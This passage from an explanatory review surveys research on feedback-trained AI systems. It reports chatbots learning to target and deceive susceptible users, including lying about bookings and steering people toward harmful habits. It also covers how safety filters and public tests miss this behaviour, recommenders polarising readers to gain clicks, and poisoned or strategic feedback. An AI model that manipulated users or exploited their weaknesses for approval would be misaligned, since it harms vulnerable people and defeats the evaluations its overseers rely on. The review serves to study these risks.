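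A filter can have this effect even if it makes both kinds of deception rarer. If 100 of 1,000 well-rated conversations contain a lie and 20 contain subtle steering, a filter that catches 95% of the lies and 10% of the steering leaves 5 lies and 18 cases of steering. Steering now makes up 78% of the deceptive examples, up from 17%, so training reinforces it more than lying.

The problem was different for therapy talk and political questions. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, and each round could move it a little further in the same direction.

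### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The second checks whether the user's stated opinion of a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics affects the model's feedback on it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence with toxic language.

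Training with only gameable users often barely changed the test scores, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. To detect the behaviour, a general test would need to include a user with the right cue and the right temptation, and these tests had neither. They also checked for insults and false quiz answers, which a warm message telling someone to keep gambling doesn't contain.

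The learned behaviour spread to situations outside the training questions, and the tests missed it there. A model trained on action advice also lied about bookings, which were not part of its training.

Adding safety data made the harm harder to detect, because the models scored better on the tests while their behaviour in therapy talk stayed harmful. A developer relying on the scores would have thought the remedy had worked. Williams and colleagues recommend checking the model's answers in the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Usually only the developer can do this, and a language model acting as judge still missed much of the subtler steering.

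### When larger models are safer

Most of these experiments used one model, and three of the four settings had only gameable users. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its three settings were therapy talk, action advice and political questions, and half the users in each were gameable. In the last two settings, it rewrote some messages so that gameable users sounded more eager for approval or more certain of their politics.

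A judge model scored how strongly each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or, on political questions, took the user's side. The team subtracted the average score for other users from the average for gameable users and recorded the largest gap during training. They then compared this gap with model size using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the gap always shrinks as models get larger) to +1 (it always grows).

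| Setting | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were less exploitative in therapy conversations and more exploitative in the other two settings. The political result is the least secure. When the team left out one model at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.72 found for all 11 models.

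To find out why therapy talk differed from action advice, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice in three steps. They first told the chatbot that it was a therapist, which alone removed the positive correlation with size. They then added notes describing gameable users as vulnerable, but the effect was uncertain. Finally, they gave both groups messages written in the same style, and the correlation came close to the one in therapy talk.

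Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to plain warnings, such as a therapist's role or a stated vulnerability, but are better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This fits the finding that models learned faster from favourite colours than from the word "gullible". But the team made the changes in a fixed order, each building on the last, so the experiment does not show what equalising the writing styles alone would do.

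Larger models could also please gameable users in therapy talk without encouraging the habit. The judge's harm score explained only 5% of the variation in reward for answers to these users, compared with 29% in action advice and 65% in political questions. In therapy talk, questions raised the reward and cautious stock phrases such as "it's crucial" lowered it. The 5% is low partly because the models seldom gave harmful answers there, and very harmful answers might still have earned more.

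Tests before training did little to predict which models would exploit users. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no gap in therapy talk before training. The 4-billion model showed none for the first half of training, then ended up more exploitative than the two smaller Qwen models. Most public safety tests were not consistent predictors either. A sycophancy test did predict exploitation in action advice, where less sycophantic models had smaller gaps, but not in therapy talk.

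### Learning from a model's own answers

Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the larger models' resistance in therapy talk to their earlier safety training. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size barely became exploitative.

Safety training can survive further training because reinforcement learning on on-policy data strengthens only answers that the current model produces. The team's training included 1,500 answers to gameable users. If a model encouraged a harmful habit once in 100 answers, about 15 examples would appear in training. If it did so once in 100,000, the chance of even one appearing would be about 1.5%. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this limit because the model imitates answers from another source, which can include answers it would never have given.

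Research on forgetting supports this explanation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closest to the original model, and that models that stay closer to the original forget less. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three tasks and tested them on others, including two sets of safety questions. Supervised fine-tuning damaged other abilities more than reinforcement learning did. Training on fresh answers from the model at each pass through the data greatly reduced the damage, but answers collected only from the original model were not enough.

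The difference may be smaller than these results imply. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported if developers choose its settings with retention in mind. Also, Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, which a model can learn to give without dropping its safe habits, whereas a gameable user rewards the model for dropping them.

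Their paper gives a formula that shows what happens then. When training charges a policy for moving away from the original model, the best policy gives answer y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the weight on the charge. Suppose a harmful answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and earns five points more than any other. With β = 1, its probability rises to about 13%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 96%. Earlier safety training makes harmful answers harder to reach, but a large enough reward can still make them the usual response.

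Eshuijs and colleagues also say that this protection is absent when a model learns from answers it did not produce, but they did not test such training. This distinction does not explain why the Gemma-2 models gave way in the earlier study, which also used each model's own latest answers. The two studies differed in several other ways.

| | Williams and colleagues | Eshuijs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
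| Training signal | Best and worst of 160 conversations, each with a different prompt | Five answers to the same prompt, compared with each other |
| Gameable users | All of them, or a varying share in therapy talk | Half |
| Length of training | Until the reward stopped rising | 300 steps |

The first row covers two algorithms, KTO and GRPO. If 1% of answers are harmful, a KTO batch of 160 has an 80% chance of containing at least one, and the ten highest-rated conversations become the positive examples. A GRPO group of five has only a 5% chance of containing one. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that rare harmful answers therefore enter training more easily with KTO. This is plausible, but GRPO goes through many groups, and nobody compared the two algorithms on the same models and users.

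The mix of users can't explain why larger models resisted while the earlier model targeted a tiny minority, because targeting should be much easier to learn when half the users are gameable than when 2% are. However, a half-and-half mix does more to reinforce a model's safe behaviour than a population of only gameable users. The algorithm, the models and the length of training could all have contributed to the difference.

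### Scripted users and real people

The main objection to both studies is that language models played the users, and their instructions included the users' weaknesses. In therapy talk, for example, the instructions for rating an answer could state that the user would like to drink and wants a reason to justify it, so encouragement to drink unsurprisingly scores well. Ratings also depended on which model played the user. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a different language model rate the same answers, only 12% of its ratings came within one point of the original ones. The harm scores are more reliable, since three of the researchers rated 150 answers and agreed with the judge almost as closely as with each other.

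Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that targeting can arise, not to measure how often it does. Only a small minority of real users would need to respond like the simulated ones for it to arise. They add that repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's reactions would be expensive and, in settings such as addiction, possibly unethical.

The first reply is convincing up to a point. The scripts explain why harmful answers won approval, but the failure of the filters and the public tests doesn't depend on how many gameable users exist. The simulations don't show whether training could find a small group of them from real feedback, which is sparse and inconsistent. The simulated users rated every conversation, but if real users gave feedback as rarely as Meta AI's users leave hearts, a million messages would bring only about 20 hearts from a gameable 2% of users. A large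 service has far more than a million messages, but its model would also have to learn to recognise people whose weaknesses and cues vary much more than they did in the scripts.

Williams and colleagues also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but Chandna and colleagues found flaws in it that weaken that support. One of these critics, Carroll, was also a joint first author of the study on targeting. The critics still accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, as the GPT-4o episode suggests, though that model's flattery was not limited to susceptible users. Even without the flaws, Wen's experiments could not have tested targeting, because the model knew nothing about the individuals who would judge its answers.

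Sharma and colleagues studied real users' conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once, in about one in 300. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions were more common when the user was vulnerable, and users tended to rate such conversations favourably. This fits the idea that a small group of users approves of harmful answers. But vulnerable people are not necessarily gameable, and the study did not test whether training on ratings had caused the pattern.

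No published experiment seems to have trained a chatbot on real people's approval and then checked whether it singles out susceptible users. In newer studies, researchers instead tell a model what to aim for. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote the option they would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with the instruction it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

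Of the 15 models, 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. The customers were again simulated and the targeting came from an instruction, so the study shows that many recent models can exploit a disclosed weakness, not that they learn to do so from approval. Models trained to spot the tactic classified 79% of replies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of at most 62% for general-purpose judges. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not seen, which is a problem for protecting small groups.

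An experiment with real people suggests that user ratings would not expose such behaviour either. As Jiang and colleagues report, Sabour and colleagues (2026) had people take advice from GPT-4o while it pursued a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the model as helpful.

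## How policies change what people want and believe

Besides singling out users who are already susceptible, a policy that values future reward can gain by changing what people want, because some tastes bring in more reward than others. A person may become easier to satisfy, perhaps because the app has far more videos about their new interest, or because people with strong opinions click more than people with mild ones. They may also become easier to predict, so they ignore fewer recommendations. A click earns the same reward whether the policy found something the person liked or changed what they liked.

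### A recommender that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering* and study it in a system that recommends political articles. They use causal influence diagrams, which distinguish decisions and rewards from other variables and have arrows showing what affects what. In the simplest diagram, a recommendation changes the recorded state, mainly past clicks, and the state determines the reward.

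That diagram leaves something out. Imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appeared in the photos. Their recorded states are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for people's real opinions and interests, which the system never observes. Recommendations can change these opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so there is a second route from decision to reward:

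recommendation → opinions → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if a policy could raise its expected reward through this route. A policy *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions. The diagram alone can show only that the route exists. Closing the route is difficult because a recommender that ignored people's responses could not learn what they like.

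To see what a policy would learn, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five readers, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The policy makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing reader multiplies that reader's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor averaging more than 1, though the chance cannot exceed 75%. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles the same way, and the centrist's chances never change.

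The policy learned through Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Credit for later clicks therefore flows back to earlier recommendations that made them more likely, even if the reader ignored those recommendations. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, a click 30 steps away counts for 97% of an immediate one.

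Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strongly left-wing reader 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first gets only 0.7 clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75%, so the 23 left-wing articles that follow get about 17. The total is about 18 clicks, 50% more than from showing only left-wing articles.

The learned policy did much the same. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. Right-wing readers got the reverse. The centrist, whose tastes the policy could not change, got articles that suited those tastes. The policy followed the same pattern with partisan readers it had not been trained on.

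A simple rule earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session, then sticking to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that policies can perform well without exploiting tampering. But about a third of this rule's random recommendations come from the opposing side, so it accidentally polarises partisan readers too. A policy that never showed them opposing articles would have made a cleaner comparison.

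The result depends on how opinions change in the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule for this on 2018 research by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. If opposing articles made readers more moderate instead, showing them would reduce clicks both now and later, so training would not favour it. The simulation also assumes that neither articles from a reader's own side nor anything outside the app affects their opinions, and that nobody leaves in annoyance. It is good evidence that Q-learning will find and use such an effect where one exists, but it does not show that real readers react this strongly.

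Polarisation here is a side effect of pursuing clicks, but it can also be deliberate. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards for polarising users or for bringing their views together. Someone who wants to shift opinion can therefore build that aim directly into the reward.

### Which tastes should count

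The polarised reader clicks more by the end and may be perfectly content. Whether the policy served them badly depends on whether we ask the reader they were before or the one they have become. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent this question, because it has a single fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore define a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, which consists of

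- a set of states, s
- a set of actions, a
- a set of cognitive states, θ, each covering everything that affects a person's judgement, such as tastes, beliefs and emotions
- a probability p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) of moving to state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state.

An action can now change the person as well as the situation, and the same event can earn a different reward under each θ.

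Suppose an app can follow one of two policies for two days. Policy A earns 5 points each day and leaves the person's tastes unchanged. Policy B earns 2 points on the first day and changes their tastes. On the second day it earns 9 points by the new tastes, but would earn only 1 by the old ones. B wins 11 to 10 if we score each day by the person's tastes on that day, but A wins 10 to 3 if we score both days by their original tastes.

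Other ways of judging need more numbers. Suppose that under the new taste, B's first day would score 6 points and each of A's days 2, and that a day without the app would score 3 under either taste. Without the app, the person's tastes would not change.

| | Total by the old taste | Total by the new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 4 |
| Policy B | 3 | 15 |
| No app | 6 | 6 |

The person prefers A under their old taste and B under their new one. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every taste the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which tastes count, and the paper compares eight ways to do this.

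| Notion of alignment | What judges the policy | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste held at each moment | B |
| Final reward | The taste held at the end, applied to everything | B |
| Initial reward | The taste held at the start | A |
| Natural-shifts reward | The tastes the person would have had without the system | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | The taste held at each moment, but the policy may not alter how tastes develop | A |
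| Myopic reward | The current taste, looking one step ahead | A |
| Privileged reward | One taste that someone has picked as the right one | A or B |
| ParetoUD | Every taste, each of which must find the policy at least as good as no system | No app |

Recommenders that learn from clicks come closest to *real-time reward*. The paper's example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The policy loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so persuading him produces a net gain from the third step.

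*Final reward* is even worse, because Bob's original objection no longer counts and converting him is worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on human ratings resembles using final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a good rating by persuading the rater.

*Initial reward* can hold people to the tastes they started with, although it seems safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his tastes, the policy would keep supplying him with them and work to revive his interest if it faded. Initial reward can also change the tastes it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A policy that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once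 he has started.

*Natural-shifts reward* allows changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't help people develop beyond them. It doesn't protect Derek either, because without the system he would go on wanting to be a poet. *Constrained real-time reward* would protect him by forbidding any influence on his tastes. Few useful systems could meet that condition, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy that meets it is to do nothing.

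*Privileged reward* depends on someone picking the right taste, which was the original problem. Carroll and colleagues include here Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Even if the right taste is picked, serving it may lead the person away from it, as Derek's case shows.

*ParetoUD*, which the paper proposes, accepts influence only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every taste the person could have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy improves on by one taste without being worse by another. In the example, B fails by the old taste (3 points against 6) and A fails by the new one (4 against 6). Rejecting A is odd, since the person would acquire the new taste only under B. ParetoUD therefore protects people well but will often forbid a system that its users would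 be glad to have.

### Planning less far ahead

*Myopic reward* removes the incentive to give up reward now in order to change someone and earn more later. In the example, B earns 3 points less than A on the first day and 4 points more on the second. With a discount factor γ, B has the higher total only if 4γ is more than 3, so γ must be above 0.75. If B gained the 4 points every day from the second day on, a γ above 3/7, or about 0.43, would be enough.

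Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic settings in which a person has two possible tastes and cannot return to the first. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, changing the person yields more total real-time reward over a long enough horizon. This is because the gain grows with each step and eventually exceeds any reward lost in making the change.

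But some harmful influence raises the reward immediately. Clickbait earns more clicks today but erodes the user's trust, which lowers the reward later. A policy trained to maximise only the next step's reward will always choose clickbait, while one trained over a longer horizon may avoid it. According to the paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Short horizons also rule out actions whose benefits are slow, such as teaching a difficult idea. The right horizon depends on which harmful actions raise the reward only after a delay and which do damage that appears only later.

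### Estimating and penalising the change

A designer could instead estimate how a new policy would change people and penalise the change during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Their method starts with records of what a recommender offered people and what they chose. A neural network estimates each person's current preferences from this history, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into a probability for every possible choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the real choices. The network can then be used to simulate how people would respond to an unreleased policy. At each step, the network estimates a person's preferences, the policy makes an offer, and the simulation draws a choice from the formula's probabilities and adds it to the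 history.

The estimate doesn't reveal whether a change is bad, so the team uses two reference points that it considers fairly safe. One is the preferences the person started with. The other is the preferences they would develop if they saw random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Training then maximises

engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

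where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. In the two-day example with only the first of these extra terms, A scores 10 + 10ν₁ and B scores 11 + 3ν₁. A wins once ν₁ is above 1/7, so even a small weight can remove a small incentive.

In the team's simulation, users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which created an incentive for a policy to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows each policy's engagement as measured by the three standards.

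| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted policy earned the most engagement, but users' choices under it scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the extra terms fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, to below even the short-sighted policy's level, and a company would have to accept that loss. The scores in the last two columns are also high partly because the policy was trained on exactly those measures.

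These figures rely on the simulation's true preferences, which no real designer would have. When the team used its estimates instead, the penalised policy still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the estimates made the unpenalised policy look better than it was, with a total of 8.91 across the three columns instead of 6.33. Overestimating such a policy is dangerous, and it may be hard to avoid because a policy that changes people drives them towards behaviour that the old records barely cover. Carroll and colleagues add that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that it left out many of the reasons real people change.

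### Education, therapy and approval on reflection

The numbers for policy B could equally describe a maths course in which a pupil dislikes the first lessons, then comes to enjoy problems they would once have hated. A penalty on preference shifts would count against the course. Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept this objection, since changing people is often the whole purpose of an educational or therapeutic system. They also show that the influence in one of their examples can look desirable when the same numbers are given a different story. The planned ADAPT trial is a real example of a system meant to change people, because its policy will earn reward for making cardiac patients feel better about being active.

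The difference between good and bad influence must therefore depend on something outside the rewards, such as how the change happens. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly, and the person remains free to reject them. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation is a harm in itself even if it fails, whereas the test in the EU's AI Act is significant harm.

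That distinction fits a conversation better than a news feed, because the simulated recommender makes no arguments and every article it shows could be true. A more useful test for a feed is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. A teacher can tell pupils what a course is supposed to do for them, but a reader who learned that an app was showing them opposing views to make them more partisan would probably object.

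Another approach is to ask people, with time and full information, whether they approve of the change, but their answer can depend on when they are asked. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her later satisfaction instead soothes her worries about her health. She ends up truly satisfied and, if asked then, would approve. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but fails for Derek, who would approve in advance of a life he comes to hate.

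Requiring people to approve of a change in their tastes both before and after it happens would protect Alice, Bob and Derek. It would also allow the maths course, provided the pupil enrolled willingly and was later glad of it. Unlike ParetoUD, it would not count objections based on tastes the person never has. It would still rule out help that people resist at first, such as some treatment for addiction. A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process cannot yet express such approval directly, because its reward functions assign value to events, not to changes in taste. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to do so.

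### Experiments on people

Three recent experiments measured how AI changes people's beliefs or attachments. In two, researchers gave a model instructions, and in the third they adjusted a model's internal activity. In none of them did researchers train a policy to cause the change.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, and others read cards slanted the same way. On policy and investments, people who talked to the model were more likely to change their views than those who read the cards. The results for supplements were mixed, and one version of the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing leanings.

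One version of the instruction told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, while another gave it only the goal and a rule against deception. In the policy conversations, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second, but the two versions changed people's views about equally often. Appeals to fear or guilt were even associated with less change. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used these appeals when people were already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure their effect.

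Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment to chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team made five versions of the chatbot by varying the strength of a steering vector, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, much as UPSHIFT does. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and the warmest talked about its own feelings and experiences.

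At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the month, people with the warmer versions felt on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Afterwards, their emotional and social health was no better, but they were nearly 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future and somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

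A moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. A policy trained only to be engaging could therefore create attachment without being rewarded for it. Training on ratings of single conversations would make this more likely, because Kirk and colleagues point out that first impressions overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later. Repeated use seems to matter, although the team did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

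The third experiment suggests that covert persuasion is hard. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but the team measured that effect straight after the conversation and ran no later survey, so nobody knows how much of it lasted.

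Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even after the team added features to bring up economic topics. But the views of people who did encounter it moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A sentence or two in passing is probably a weak argument. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

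These limits apply less to a recommender, which chooses everything in the feed and doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise a subject. The limits might also be weaker for a policy trained to persuade. Velez and colleagues automatically refined their instruction, but they optimised it to raise the subject often, naturally and equally for both sides, not to change minds. They note that training a model for persuasion can make it more persuasive.

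Twitter's far-sighted notification policy may be the closest thing to a live test of the theory. It was designed on the assumption that it could make users more responsive, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure whether what users wanted changed.

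## How people can manipulate a system that learns from them

People can also change a policy on purpose. Someone who enjoys a song may still skip it because they don't want a week of similar ones. To test how common this behaviour is, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour like this on real platforms, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

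These listeners mostly wanted to help the algorithm serve them. But their reactions depended on what they believed about the algorithm, so data collected under one algorithm may mislead the designers of the next one.

The stakes are higher when many people share one policy, because someone who changes it for themselves changes it for everyone. Bad feedback can then take several forms:

- *Mistaken feedback* is honest but wrong, as when a rater misses an error.
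- *Exaggeration* overstates a real preference to get a better result.
- A *coordinated campaign* combines many people or accounts to push the policy in one direction. Its members may be sincere.
- *Poisoning* is feedback meant to plant a harmful behaviour, such as repeating a false claim.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats strategic feedback and poisoning as a single design problem, but they need different remedies. A rule for combining feedback can remove the benefit of exaggerating, but it can't make a poisoner harmless, because even a poisoner's honest feedback would favour the harmful behaviour.

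### An average and a median

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. The first person thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6, so honest ratings average 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think it deserves.

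The others can exaggerate too. If they both report 9, the average is 6, exactly what they want, and the critic, already at 0, can't lower it. The critic ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest, and the designers can learn little about what anyone thinks from ratings of 0, 9 and 9.

The median, or middle value, of the honest ratings is 6, and it stays at 6 if the critic reports 0. A larger example shows why exaggeration fails. Suppose five people want values of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, so the median is 5. Anyone who wants less than 5 can report any number below 5 without moving the median, and reporting a number above 5 can only move it further from what they want. The reverse is true for the people who want 7 and 8, and the person who wants 5 already has it.

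This argument requires that preferences lie on a single scale and that each person has one favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the person who wants 3 would rather have 7 than 5, they can report 7 and get it.

The median also does not protect against extra accounts. If the person who wants 3 opens two more accounts and reports 0 from both, the seven reports are 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the median is 3. Conitzer and colleagues note that this matters for online votes, though not for a show of hands in a meeting.

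### Choices that don't fit on one scale

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies when at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order. Under these conditions, a rule that doesn't use chance can ensure that nobody ever gains by misreporting only if it follows the same person every time. The theorem doesn't apply to the median because a single scale rules out many rankings, such as preferring 3 to 7 and 7 to 5.

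Suppose 100 people vote on how a chatbot should answer medical questions. Forty-five want brief answers and 40 want detailed ones. The other 15 want the chatbot to ask questions first, with detailed answers as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, brief answers win. If the 15 vote for detailed answers instead, detailed answers win 55 to 45. The 15 are better off, but the designers see no demand for the style they wanted most.

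Standard training on pooled comparisons has a similar weakness. Conitzer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this training implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. A rater can therefore help their favourite option by ranking a strong rival last, even below options they like less.

The theorem doesn't show how often lying benefits the liar or how much damage it does. Lying is harder for people who don't know the rule or how others will vote, but designers can't count on that ignorance.

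### The price of honest reporting

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a method *strategyproof* if no rater can increase their expected benefit from the final policy by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report.

One of their examples shows how an existing method fails when a rater lies. Applied to chatbot answers, suppose one rater values only detail and the other only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A has the higher total benefit, 1 against 0.75. Now the rater who values detail pretends to dislike warmth as much as the other rater likes it. The two opinions on warmth cancel out, so the method counts only detail and chooses B. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75,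 and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can wipe out almost all of the possible benefit, however many honest raters there are.

Full protection against manipulation also limits how much benefit a system can guarantee. With k raters and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit, which is 10% for ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must either always follow one rater or choose between two fixed outcomes. The rater it follows may be the only one who benefits, or the two fixed outcomes may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

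The team therefore settled for approximate strategyproofness, which leaves a small possible gain from lying. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters, allowing for every value within the margins.
3. It scores each policy by the worst result under any of these medians and picks the policy with the highest score.

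Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the first rater reports −1 instead of 0.2, the average weight drops from 0.43 to 0.03, but the median stays at 0.5.

The limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. In return, the policy may fall short of the best one by an amount on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The first term arises because the median differs from the average, and more raters reduce it. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and more raters increase it. Going from 25 to 100 raters halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater makes 16 times as many comparisons.

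The guarantee also assumes that a policy can set each feature independently of the others, which splits one complicated choice into several choices, each along a single scale. Real features often conflict. For example, an answer can't be both brief and exhaustive. The algorithm also requires each comparison to be labelled with the rater who supplied it, so it can't use anonymous pooled data.

A system could also remove the incentive to lie by picking a person at random for each question and answering as that person would like. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when the system picks them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single model can at least approximately reproduce this lottery's average effect if preferences depend linearly on features. In four sets of real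 preferences, covering kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible benefit. In theory the loss can be almost total when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

### One user's votes

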